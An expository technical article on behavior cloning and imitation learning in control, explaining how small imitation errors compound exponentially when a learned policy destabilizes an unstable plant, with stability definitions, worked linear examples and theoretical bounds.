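# Exponential error growth when imitating a stable expert in an unstable system

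## Plants, policies and two meanings of stability

Imitation learning trains a machine to act using examples. A person or an existing controller performs a task, a recorder stores the situation and the action at each moment, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those actions. Engineers have used the method for robot arms, navigation and self-driving cars. Its well-known weakness is that the fitted rule makes small mistakes, which carry the machine into situations that the recordings hardly cover, where the rule may do worse.

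How much harm this does depends on the machine as well as the rule. In some systems a small disturbance dies out by itself, and in others it grows until a controller corrects it. In control theory, "stable" can mean that disturbances die out without a controller or that they die out with one. The difference matters in imitation because the controller is replaced. An expert can hold an unstable system steady indefinitely, while a copy that closely matches the expert's recorded actions can still lose control of it, with an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

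### A pole on a cart

Take a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. A motor pushes the cart left or right, and the pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving under it. Engineers call the system under control, here cart and pole together, the *plant*. Four numbers describe its *state* $x$: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *action* $u$ is the force that the motor applies. Time runs in steps, and the plant amounts to a rule $f$ for the next state:

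$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action from the current state, $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, or sometimes from the history as well. The *expert* $\pi^\star$ is the policy that produced the demonstrations, and the *imitator* $\hat\pi$ is the policy learned from them. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps for which the imitator must act. A controller that acts fifty times a second and must balance the pole for ten seconds has a horizon of 500.

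One could try to balance the pole by writing down 500 forces beforehand and playing them through the motor with the sensors switched off. This is *open loop* operation, and the pole would soon be on the floor. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give the engineer's usual reason for avoiding long stretches of it: a small error in the model, or a disturbance that nobody foresaw, makes the planned actions wrong for the state that the plant is really in. In *closed loop* the policy reads the state at every step and reacts to it. Substituting the policy into the plant gives

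$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)),$$

which is a new system with no free action left in it.

The closed loop can behave quite differently from the plant. Suppose, for illustration, that the tilt near the upright position follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the motor's input. With the motor off, the tilt grows by a fifth at every step. An expert that plays $u_t = -0.7\,x_t$ turns this into $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$, and the tilt halves at every step. With several state variables, a linear plant $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ under a linear policy $u_t = Kx_t$ becomes $x_{t+1} = (A+BK)\,x_t$. The plant is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude less than one. The closed loop is stable exactly when the same is true of $A+BK$, and either condition can hold without the other.

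### On-expert error and execution error

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that receives the states and actions from $n$ expert demonstrations, each starting from a random state and lasting $H$ steps. The learner does not know $f$ and cannot experiment on the plant or ask the expert for more information. *Behavior cloning*, the simplest method under these rules, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit $\hat\pi$ so that its actions match the expert's as closely as possible at the recorded states.

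The natural score for such a fit is the *on-expert error*. For deterministic policies, in its simplest form, it is

$$E_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\|\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^\star(x_t)\big\|\right].$$

Here the expert drives the cart. At each state it visits, we compare the force the imitator would have chosen with the force the expert chose, then add up the differences and average over starting states. Simchowitz and colleagues mostly use a root-mean-square variant, and Zhang and colleagues square the differences. Recordings held back from training are enough to estimate this number.

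*Execution error* concerns what happens when the imitator drives. Simchowitz and colleagues define it through a cost, such as the tilt of the pole, summed over the task:

$$E_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(x_t,u_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(x_t,u_t)\right].$$

The cost of a single step lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the state and action do. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the gap between the two runs directly. Start expert and imitator from the same state, write $x^\star_t, u^\star_t$ for the expert's run and $\hat x_t, \hat u_t$ for the imitator's, and take

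$$E_{\text{traj}}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \min\Big\{1,\ \|\hat x_t - x^\star_t\|^2 + \|\hat u_t - u^\star_t\|^2\Big\}\right].$$

An upper bound on the trajectory gap implies an upper bound on the cost gap for every smooth cost of this kind. The cap at 1 keeps a rare trajectory that diverges from dominating the average. It also limits any exponential growth, just as a pole cannot fall further once it has hit the track.

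*Compounding error* is the growth of execution error relative to on-expert error as the horizon $H$ lengthens. It happens because each mistaken action changes the state from which the next action follows. It is exponential if the ratio of the two errors grows at least as fast as $b^H$ for some $b > 1$, until it reaches the ceiling. Even with $b = 1.05$, this factor is about forty billion at $H = 500$, so in practice no achievable on-expert error would be small enough.

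### Stability when something keeps pushing

The eigenvalue test covers undisturbed linear systems. An imitator disturbs the system at every step, and most robots are not linear, so the theory needs a definition of stability that accounts for inputs. The standard one is *input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag, a mathematician then at Rutgers University, introduced in 1989 (Grüne, 2004, *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*).

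Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, builds it up from the linear case. A stable linear system in continuous time satisfies

$$|x(t)| \le c\,e^{-\lambda t}\,|x(0)| + c\,\sup_{s \le t}|u(s)|$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $\lambda$. The effect of the starting state fades exponentially, and what remains is at most proportional to the largest input so far. Sontag then asks what survives a nonlinear change of variables, on the principle that stability should not depend on the coordinates. The two proportional terms turn into curves. For a system that moves in steps, the result reads

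$$\|x_t\| \le \beta\big(\|x_1\|,\, t-1\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{k<t}\|u_k\|\Big).$$

The function $\beta$ increases with the size of the starting state and falls to zero as time passes. The function $\gamma$ is zero at zero and increases from there. So wherever the system starts, its state eventually becomes small if the inputs are small.

This is a stronger requirement than settling when undisturbed. Sontag's example is the equation $\dot x = -\arctan x + u$. With $u = 0$ the state always returns to zero. But the restoring term never exceeds $\pi/2$, about 1.57, so a constant input of 2 pushes the state to infinity. He also describes a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard tracking controller. The arm settles on any constant target, but some bounded moving targets destabilize it through a kind of nonlinear resonance. An imitator's mistakes also vary from step to step, so an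 expert that only settles when undisturbed offers little protection against them.

### Why imitation compares trajectories

Input-to-state stability concerns the state's distance from a fixed point. This works when the task is to keep a pole upright in the middle of the track. But when a cart has to carry the pole from one end of the track to the other, the expert's own state keeps moving, so the imitator's distance from a fixed point is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for using a stronger property.

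Even where a fixed point exists, the bound does not guarantee what an imitator needs, which is that nearly equal actions lead to nearly equal trajectories. Applying the bound to two trajectories separately and combining the results with the triangle inequality shows only that, after the $\beta$ terms have faded, their distance is at most $\gamma(\max\|u_k\|) + \gamma(\max\|u'_k\|)$. This sum need not vanish when the two input sequences are identical.

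David Angeli's *incremental input-to-state stability* (2002) repairs this by putting differences everywhere. Ingalls and Sontag, in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems*, restate his definition in continuous time, and *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses the counterpart for systems that move in steps:

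$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le \beta\big(\|x_1 - x'_1\|,\, t-1\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{k<t}\|u_k - u'_k\|\Big)$$

for every pair of starting states and every pair of input sequences. If the inputs agree, the $\gamma$ term is zero and the trajectories converge, wherever they are heading. Ingalls and Sontag treat the two trajectories as a single run of a larger system made of two copies of the original, which lets them reuse the older theory on the difference.

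The ordinary property is a special case of the incremental one. If the primed trajectory stays at a rest point at zero with zero input, the incremental bound reduces to Sontag's. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) notes this implication and a minor drawback. When the incremental property is defined with ordinary distance, it can depend on the choice of coordinates, which Sontag had set out to avoid.

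### The exponential form

Recent work on imitation mostly uses a version with explicit constants. In the form that Simchowitz and colleagues give it, a system $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t)$ is *exponentially incrementally stable* if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two input sequences,

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

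The left side is the distance between the trajectories after $t$ steps. The term $C\rho^t\|x_1 - x'_1\|$ bounds the effect of the initial gap, and each summand bounds the effect of the difference between the inputs at step $k$. The most recent difference has weight $C$, and the weight is multiplied by $\rho$ for each step further back. The constant $C$ allows a gap to widen for a while before it closes. The constant $\rho$ determines how fast the weights shrink; at $\rho = 0.9$, the weight of a difference halves in about seven steps.

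If the inputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the sum stays below $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ for any horizon. With $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the bound is $20\,\varepsilon$.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. Assuming it makes an impossibility proof more telling, because imitation fails even under favorable conditions, but it is a rather optimistic assumption for a guarantee. No controller can make a real cart satisfy it, because beyond some tilt the motor's maximum force cannot bring the pole back. Zhang and colleagues note that their results extend, with changes, to slower decay and to local versions of the condition. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) develops a local version for random dynamics. Its bound has to hold only while the actions of the two runs differ by at most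 some distance $d$, and even then it may fail with a small probability $\delta$. Statements about the cart expert's stability are best read in this local sense.

### One definition, two systems

The definition applies to any rule that takes a state and an input, and the literature on imitation applies it to two.

The first is the plant, $f(x,u)$. Its input is the whole action, so the definition compares two copies of the plant that run through action sequences fixed in advance. A plant that satisfies the definition is *open-loop stable*. The cart and pole do not satisfy it. If one pole starts exactly upright and another starts slightly tilted, the poles move apart even when both carts' motors receive the same forces. In the one-number version, the gap after $t$ steps is $1.2^t$ times the initial gap, which no choice of $C$ and $\rho < 1$ can bound.

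The other system is the expert's loop, $f(x, \pi^\star(x) + u)$, where $u$ now stands for an error added to the expert's action, for instance by a faulty motor. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* likewise treats actuator errors as inputs to the closed loop. If the expert's loop satisfies the definition, the expert recovers from every bounded disturbance of its actions, and we call the loop *closed-loop stable*. The one-dimensional loop $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$ satisfies the definition with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

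All four combinations occur.

| | Expert's loop stable | Expert's loop unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Plant stable | A room whose heater gives less power as the air warms. At any fixed power the room drifts to one temperature, whatever it was before. | A shower with a long pipe. At a fixed tap setting the water settles, but a bather who turns the tap hard before the new water arrives swings between scalding and cold. |
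| Plant unstable | The pole on the cart, under a controller that moves the cart beneath the pole in time. | The same pole and cart, under a controller that reacts too weakly or too late. |

Research on imitation deals almost entirely with experts whose loop is stable, since there is little point in copying the others. But feedback can also make a loop unstable when the plant needs no control, as in the shower example. What counts as the plant is also partly a choice. If a robot arm has low-level controllers that track position commands, then for a policy that issues those commands, the plant is the arm together with its controllers, and it is often stable.

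### Stability belongs to the pair

An imitator can destabilize the plant even when the expert's loop is stable. The imitator's action equals the expert's action plus some difference, $\hat\pi(x) = \pi^\star(x) + u$, and the expert's loop damps every such $u$. But the bound depends on the differences at the states the imitator reaches, while the on-expert error measures them at the states the expert visited. If the imitator destabilizes the plant, these "input perturbations" themselves grow exponentially, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the damping does not keep the state small.

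Whether that happens depends on the imitator's own loop, $f(x, \hat\pi(x) + u)$. In the one-number example, an imitator that plays $u_t = k\,x_t$ produces $x_{t+1} = (1.2 + k)\,x_t$, which is stable only if $k$ lies between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$. The expert's $-0.7$ is inside that range, but with an imitator's $k = -0.1$ the tilt grows by a tenth at every step. The range depends on the 1.2, which is a property of the plant and does not appear in the expert's policy.

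The same policy can keep one stable plant stable and make another unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with a pair of two-dimensional linear plants, but a one-dimensional example also shows it. Suppose one plant is $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t$, with an expert that chooses $u_t = -0.9\,x_t$, and the other is $x_{t+1} = -0.9\,x_t + u_t$, with an expert that chooses $u_t = 0.9\,x_t$. Both plants are stable without control, and each expert brings its own plant to zero in a single step. If the experts are swapped, the state grows in magnitude by a factor of $1.8$ at every step, or about 357 over ten steps.

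Neither expert changed in the exchange, so closed-loop stability must be a property of the policy and the plant together. The expert's demonstrations come from one such pair. When the imitator takes over the motor, it forms another pair with the same plant, and the expert's stability does not guarantee that this new loop is stable.

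## How an imitator's small mistakes grow, step by step

Start the expert and the imitator from the same state and let each drive its own copy of the plant. Write $d_t = \hat x_t - x^\star_t$ for the gap between the two runs, so that $d_1 = 0$, and

$$m_t = \hat\pi(\hat x_t) - \pi^\star(\hat x_t)$$

for the imitator's mistake at step $t$. This is the difference between the action the imitator takes and the action the expert would have taken at the same state. The imitator's run is then the expert's policy plus a mistake, $\hat x_{t+1} = f(\hat x_t, \pi^\star(\hat x_t) + m_t)$. For a linear plant $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ and a linear expert $u_t = K^\star x_t$, subtracting the expert's run gives

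$$d_{t+1} = (A + BK^\star)\,d_t + B\,m_t.$$

The matrix $A + BK^\star$ is the expert's loop, and since that loop is stable, it wears the old gap down. The term $Bm_t$ adds the new mistake. Zhang and colleagues use the same recursion for smooth nonlinear plants, where it holds approximately for small gaps and the matrices change along the expert's path. For gaps of any size one can fall back on exponential incremental stability. The two runs start together and differ only in the input $m$, so

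$$\|d_{t+1}\| \le \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|m_k\|.$$

Mistakes of at most $\varepsilon$ thus keep the gap below the familiar $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, and the expert's stability promises nothing more.

But each mistake $m_t$ occurs at the imitator's state $\hat x_t$, while training measures mistakes at the expert's state $x^\star_t$. At the first step the two states are the same, so the training error describes $m_1$ correctly. That mistake then moves the imitator off the expert's path by $Bm_1$, and $m_2$ is the mistake it makes at this new state. If that mistake is larger, the gap widens, and $m_3$ occurs even further from the expert's path.

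One can also rearrange the recursion so that the training error appears in it. With a linear imitator $\hat K$, possibly with a constant offset, the mistake at $\hat x_t$ equals the mistake at $x^\star_t$ plus $(\hat K - K^\star)d_t$. Substituting gives

$$d_{t+1} = (A + B\hat K)\,d_t + B\big[\hat\pi(x^\star_t) - \pi^\star(x^\star_t)\big].$$

The gap itself is unchanged. The driving term is now the quantity that training makes small, but the matrix multiplying the gap is the imitator's loop. The gap can therefore be written using the expert's loop with mistakes at the imitator's states, or the imitator's loop with mistakes at the expert's states. A guarantee based only on the expert's stability and a low training error would need the expert's loop with mistakes at the expert's states, and no rearrangement produces that combination.

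*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) derives a continuous-time version for robots that deal with moving objects, such as an arm playing air hockey. The gap has two parts, one for the paddle and one for the puck, and each affects the other. Near the recorded data, the linearized gap shrinks to zero if and only if every eigenvalue of the combined matrix has a negative real part. That matrix includes the slope of the learned policy, which is how its action changes as the state changes. The usual training loss compares only actions at the recorded states, so it doesn't directly constrain the slope.

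### How much the expert's loop can absorb

Suppose the mistake grows at most in proportion to the distance from the expert's path:

$$\|m_t\| \le e + \ell\,\|d_t\|.$$

Here $e$ is the largest mistake on the path, and $\ell$ is the extra mistake per unit of distance from the path. If both policies have bounded slopes, setting $\ell$ to the sum of their largest slopes always works, but a small enough $\ell$ may not work.

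Let $D$ be a ceiling that the gap has respected so far. Every mistake so far was then at most $e + \ell D$, so the next gap is at most $C(e + \ell D)/(1-\rho)$. If this is no larger than $D$, the gap respects the ceiling at the next step too, and so on forever. The smallest ceiling with this property solves $D = C(e+\ell D)/(1-\rho)$, which gives

$$\|d_t\| \;\le\; \frac{Ce/(1-\rho)}{1 - C\ell/(1-\rho)} \qquad\text{for all } t, \text{ provided } C\ell < 1-\rho.$$

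The numerator is the bound for mistakes of constant size $e$, and the denominator accounts for mistakes that the gap itself causes. The bound does not depend on the horizon. With $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, $\ell$ must be below 0.05. At $\ell = 0.04$ the bound is $100e$, five times its value at $\ell = 0$.

To see what happens beyond the threshold, take the worst case that the stability definition allows, in which every inequality holds with equality. At each step the old sum shrinks by $\rho$ and a new mistake enters with weight $C$, so the gap's size $s_t$ follows

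$$s_{t+1} = (\rho + C\ell)\,s_t + Ce.$$

If $\rho + C\ell$ is below one, $s_t$ settles at the ceiling just derived. If it equals one, $s_t$ grows by $Ce$ per step, and if it is above one, $s_t$ grows exponentially. Exponential growth is therefore possible but not certain, because this calculation counts every mistake as pushing the state outward, while some push it back.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related result: the gap stays below $\varepsilon$ if the imitator's mistakes are at most $(1-\rho)\varepsilon/C$ throughout a tube around the expert's path. Substituting $e + \ell\varepsilon$ for the mistake gives the ceiling above in another form. Their condition is less demanding because the tube has radius $\varepsilon$ only in the directions in which wrong actions can push the state, and a much smaller radius, of order $\varepsilon^2$, in the others. But the tube still has some thickness,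 and the expert's recordings run along its center line. Held-out recordings can be used to estimate the typical size of the mistakes on that line (though an average can hide a rare large one), but they don't provide a direct measurement of $\ell$.

### Four imitators of one expert

A system with a single state variable illustrates all of this. Let the plant be $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t$ and the expert $u_t = -1.2\,x_t$. The expert's loop multiplies the state by 0.3 at every step, so $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$, and the threshold is $\ell = 0.7$. Suppose that every demonstration starts at $x = 0$. The expert has nothing to correct, so the state stays at 0 and every recorded pair is state 0, action 0. The gap between the imitator and the expert is then the imitator's state.

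| Imitator | Mistake at the recorded state | Loop factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -1.2x$ | 0 | 0.3 | A gap of 0.001 falls below a millionth in 6 steps |
| $u = -1.2x + 0.001$ | 0.001 | 0.3 | The gap settles near 0.0014 |
| $u = -0.4x$ | 0 | 1.1 | A gap of 0.001 passes 1 at step 73 |
| $u = 0$ | 0 | 1.5 | A gap of 0.001 passes 1 at step 18 |

If the imitator has the right gain and a constant bias, the gap follows $d_{t+1} = 0.3\,d_t + 0.001$. Starting from zero, it grows to 0.001, 0.0013, 0.00139 and so on, approaching $0.001/0.7$. With $e = 0.001$ and $\ell = 0$, the bound gives the same number.

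The imitator with gain $-0.4$ corrects too weakly. Its mistake relative to the expert is $0.8x$, so $\ell = 0.8$. The expert's loop alone would shrink the gap to 0.3 of its size at each step, but the mistake adds back 0.8, so the gap is multiplied by 1.1. With gain 0, the mistake is $1.2x$ and the factor is 1.5, the same as for the plant without control. In both cases, the actual factor equals the worst-case factor $\rho + C\ell$. The worst-case factor is too pessimistic for an imitator that overreacts. A gain of $-2.2$ gives $\ell = 1$, well past the threshold, but the loop factor is $-0.7$, so the state changes sign at each step while shrinking.

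The gains $-1.2$, $-0.4$ and $0$ all fit the recordings perfectly, so the data can't identify the right one. Many least-squares routines break such ties by choosing the smallest coefficient, which here is 0, the worst of the three. Ranking the four imitators in the table by on-expert error even gives the wrong order, because the only one with a nonzero error is one that works.

An imitator with a bad gain and no bias would stay at zero if it started at exactly zero. The initial error could come from a rounded sensor reading, a slightly different starting position, or the imitator's own bias. With a bias of 0.001 and a start at exactly zero, the gain-0 imitator passes 1 after 16 steps, and the one with gain $-0.4$ does so after 49. Exponential failure therefore requires both a small initial error and a loop that amplifies it. Training can make the initial error very small without changing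 the loop.

### What extra accuracy buys

If a gap starts at $\delta$ and grows by a factor $b$ per step, it reaches size $\Delta$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\ln b}$$

steps. The accuracy $\delta$ enters only through its logarithm. Halving the initial gap adds $\ln 2/\ln b$ steps, which is about 1.7 steps at a factor of 1.5 and about 7.3 at a factor of 1.1. To make the imitator last twice as long before the gap passes 1, one has to square the initial gap, from 0.001 to 0.000001.

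An imitator can't stay close to the expert over long horizons when errors grow this way. If the gap grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, an initial gap of $10^{-16}$, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for numbers near one, passes 1 at step 91. Keeping the gap below 1 for 500 steps would require an initial gap of about $10^{-88}$.

More data are an inefficient way to add those steps. At the fastest of the standard learning rates that Zhang and colleagues quote, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Halving the error then takes four times as many demonstrations, and at a loop factor of 1.5 that adds only 1.7 steps. Reducing the loop factor helps far more. Moving the gain from 0 to $-0.4$ increases the number of steps before failure from 18 to 73, and moving it past $-0.5$ prevents failure altogether. Additional demonstrations therefore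 help a lot if they correct the gain, but very little if they only make the imitator more precise at states where it was already right.

### A plant that needs no control

The plant $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$ halves any disturbance at each step when left alone, so an imitator that does nothing is safe. An imitator with a gain of $+0.8$ has a loop factor of $0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$, so a gap of 0.001 grows past 1 at step 27. If the demonstrations again stay at zero, a gain of $+0.8$ fits them as well as any other gain.

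The closed loop is stable for gains between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ on the unstable plant, and between $-1.5$ and $0.5$ on the stable one. Both ranges are two units wide, but only the stable plant's range includes zero, so an imitator that has learned nothing does no harm there. To stabilize the unstable plant, the imitator must have learned a roughly correct gain.

Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a policy of doing nothing keeps a stable plant stable but fails to copy the expert wherever the expert acts. An imitator has to act to perform the task, and each response it copies changes the feedback loop. When the system has more than one state variable, even a correctly copied response can make the loop less stable.

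### Directions the demonstrations never visit

With several state variables, demonstrations can vary widely and still not determine the imitator's closed-loop behavior. Suppose all the recorded states lie in a plane or some other subspace. A linear imitator that fits the demonstrations perfectly must respond as the expert does to every state in that subspace, but its response to a state outside it is arbitrary, just as the gain was arbitrary when every state was zero.

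One of the plants that Simchowitz and colleagues construct shows how badly this can go. With their free parameter set to 0.4, it is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.4 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix} x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{bmatrix} -1.4 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{bmatrix} x_t \ \text{ (expert)}.$$

The plant is stable without control, since both its eigenvalues are 0.8. Every demonstration starts with the first coordinate at zero. The expert keeps it there, and the second coordinate shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. From these demonstrations, a learner can work out the second column of the expert's matrix, which sets its response to the second coordinate. The first column has no effect on the demonstrations, because it is always multiplied by zero.

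Let the imitator copy the second column exactly and put zeros in the first. It then responds correctly to everything it has seen and does nothing about the rest. Adding its matrix to the plant's gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.4 & 0 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the first coordinate now grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. A deviation of 0.001 in that coordinate passes 1 at step 21. The uncontrolled plant kept its first coordinate in check through the coupling of 0.6 with the second. The expert cancels that coupling and controls the first coordinate directly instead. The imitator has copied only the cancellation. Simchowitz and colleagues combine this plant with a second one to prove that no choice of first column is safe for both.

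Some unvisited directions are harmless. The imitator's mistakes enter the plant only through its actions, so they cannot push the state directly in a direction that the actions do not affect. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a standard object from control theory, the *controllability Gramian*. For a linear plant it is

$$W_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} (A+BK^\star)^{s-1} B B^\top \big((A+BK^\star)^{s-1}\big)^{\top}.$$

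The controllability Gramian is the covariance of the gap between the imitator's state and the expert's that would result if independent random errors of unit variance disturbed the expert's actions at every step. Action errors push the state most easily along directions with large eigenvalues. Errors compound slowly in directions with small eigenvalues, so an imitator can be less accurate there. The dangerous directions are those that wrong actions easily reach but the demonstrations don't cover.

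*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) gives a physical example. It models a plasma, which is a gas of charged particles, as two streams running in opposite directions around a ring. A small ripple in the density creates an electric field, which can strengthen the ripple. On the ring used in the paper, ripples of exactly two wavelengths grow without intervention, at rates of about 0.296 and 0.257 per unit of time. The expert applies an outside field that exactly cancels the plasma's own field, so the particles drift freely and the plasma's field dies away.

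Every demonstration starts with a ripple of the longer wavelength only, and under the expert the shorter one never appears. The imitator that Xia and colleagues construct cancels the field of the longer ripple, ignores the shorter one, and adds a constant field of size $\varepsilon$ in the shape of the shorter one. At the expert's states its mistake is exactly $\varepsilon$, as small as one likes. To leading order, the amplitude $a$ of the shorter ripple then obeys $\dot a = 0.257\,a + c$, where the constant $c$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. This is the gain-0 imitator with a small bias, in continuous time. For small enough initial ripples, Xia and colleagues prove that the field reaches a fixed size, independent of $\varepsilon$, by the time

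$$T = \frac{1}{0.257}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{constant}}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

so halving $\varepsilon$ delays the failure by about 2.7 units of time.

They also trained policies in simulation, on 400 and on 1,200 expert runs. Tripling the data delayed the instability but did not remove it. This fits the logarithm but is not a clean test of it. The simulated runs started with two ripples, both present in the demonstrations, and the policies received readings from only four density sensors, while the expert had access to the whole state. The missing information could account for some of the failure.

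### Demonstrations that start away from zero

For the one-variable plant, starting the expert at $x = 1$ solves the problem. The expert then passes through 1, 0.3 and 0.09 while choosing the actions $-1.2$, $-0.36$ and $-0.108$, and any one of these state-action pairs determines that the gain is $-1.2$. The imitator with gain $-0.4$ now misses the first action by 0.8, and the one with gain 0 misses it by 1.2, so both have nonzero on-expert error. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a learner can copy a linear expert exactly from enough noiseless demonstrations. Their impossibility proofs therefore require an expert with a nonlinear part that no finite set of demonstrations can determine.

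Xia and colleagues prove a version for linear plants with any finite number of state variables. They require the expert's states to vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction. A wrong gain then produces a wrong action for at least one recorded state, so if the training error is small enough, the imitator's gain must be close to the expert's. Since eigenvalues change continuously with the gain, the imitator's loop is stable too, and the remaining error does not grow with the horizon.

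Much of this difference between plasmas and finite-dimensional linear systems comes from the demonstrations, although the paper presents it as fundamental. The plasma expert never excites one of the two unstable ripples, whereas the linear theorem assumes that the expert excites every direction. The two-variable plant above fails in the same way as the plasma when its expert leaves out a direction. The plasma is special because it has infinitely many directions, and no set of demonstrations with finite total variance can vary by a fixed amount in all of them.

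Even in one dimension, a good expert's runs contain little information about its gain, because the expert removes the deviations needed to learn it. The precision of a least-squares estimate of the gain depends on the sum of squared states, and the first step contributes 91 percent of that sum in a run from $x = 1$. Starting closer to zero also makes the estimate less precise. If the recorder adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the actions it stores, a run from $x = 1$ gives the gain to within about 0.01, while a run from $x = 0.01$ gives it to within about 0.95. If the errors are normally distributed, roughly one in three fits from the smaller start produces an unstable loop.

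However far from zero they start, these runs also can't show how wrong an imitator may be before it loses control, even though they show what the expert does. The expert's loop multiplies the state by 0.3, but a different plant, $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t$, would produce exactly the same recordings under the same expert. A gain of 0 is safe on that plant but not on the original one.

Robot policies show signs of the same gap in their training. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested policies cloned from demonstrations on three collections of simulated manipulation tasks, by disturbing them and checking whether the disturbance shrank. Under one setting of the test, only 3 to 88 of the sampled moments per task counted as clearly stable, against hundreds that did not. The paper suggests that demonstrations teach a policy little about recovering from deviations,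 and proposes adding disturbed states with the matching corrections to the training data. The tests show that disturbances seldom shrink, but they don't establish that the lack of recovery examples is the reason.

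## Why bounds for discrete actions do not carry over

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the best-known theorem about behavior cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They showed that the imitator's extra cost grows at most with the square of the horizon, which is much slower than exponential growth. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains the idea with a car in a video game. The only actions are "steer left" and "steer right", and one wrong choice takes the car toward the edge of the road, where further wrong choices are more likely.

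Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's run. Start both from the same state and, if the plant is random, give both the same luck. Until the first disagreement the two runs are identical. The chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. After one, assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most $H$. Multiplying gives

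$$E_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) \le H\varepsilon \cdot H = H^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth really is quadratic. One can picture it as an imitator that writes a sequence of two symbols and works out each symbol from the one it has just written. After one slip everything it writes is wrong, until a second slip puts it right again. The expected number of wrong symbols is

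$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12.$$

With one slip per thousand symbols, this comes to 4.7 wrong symbols at $H = 100$ and 17.7 at $H = 200$, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the number of wrong symbols. The corresponding bounds are 10 and 40.

Nothing in the argument mentions the plant. The pole on the cart gets the same bound as a plant that needs no control, because a fallen pole costs at most 1 per step. The expert's ability to recover does help in a second theorem by Ross and colleagues, which bounds the extra cost by $uH\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and it stays small when the expert recovers within a few steps. But here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate at the states the imitator visits, so the theorem has the same gap as the earlier bounds based on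 the expert's loop. (The same paper's DAgger method closes it by asking the expert for labels at those states.)

### Counting runs instead of steps

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra removed much of the dependence on the horizon. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the theorem. It assumes a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that contains the expert, and a total reward per run between 0 and $R$. The learner picks the candidate with the smallest *log loss*, which means the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator loses at most a constant times

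$$R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The horizon does not appear.

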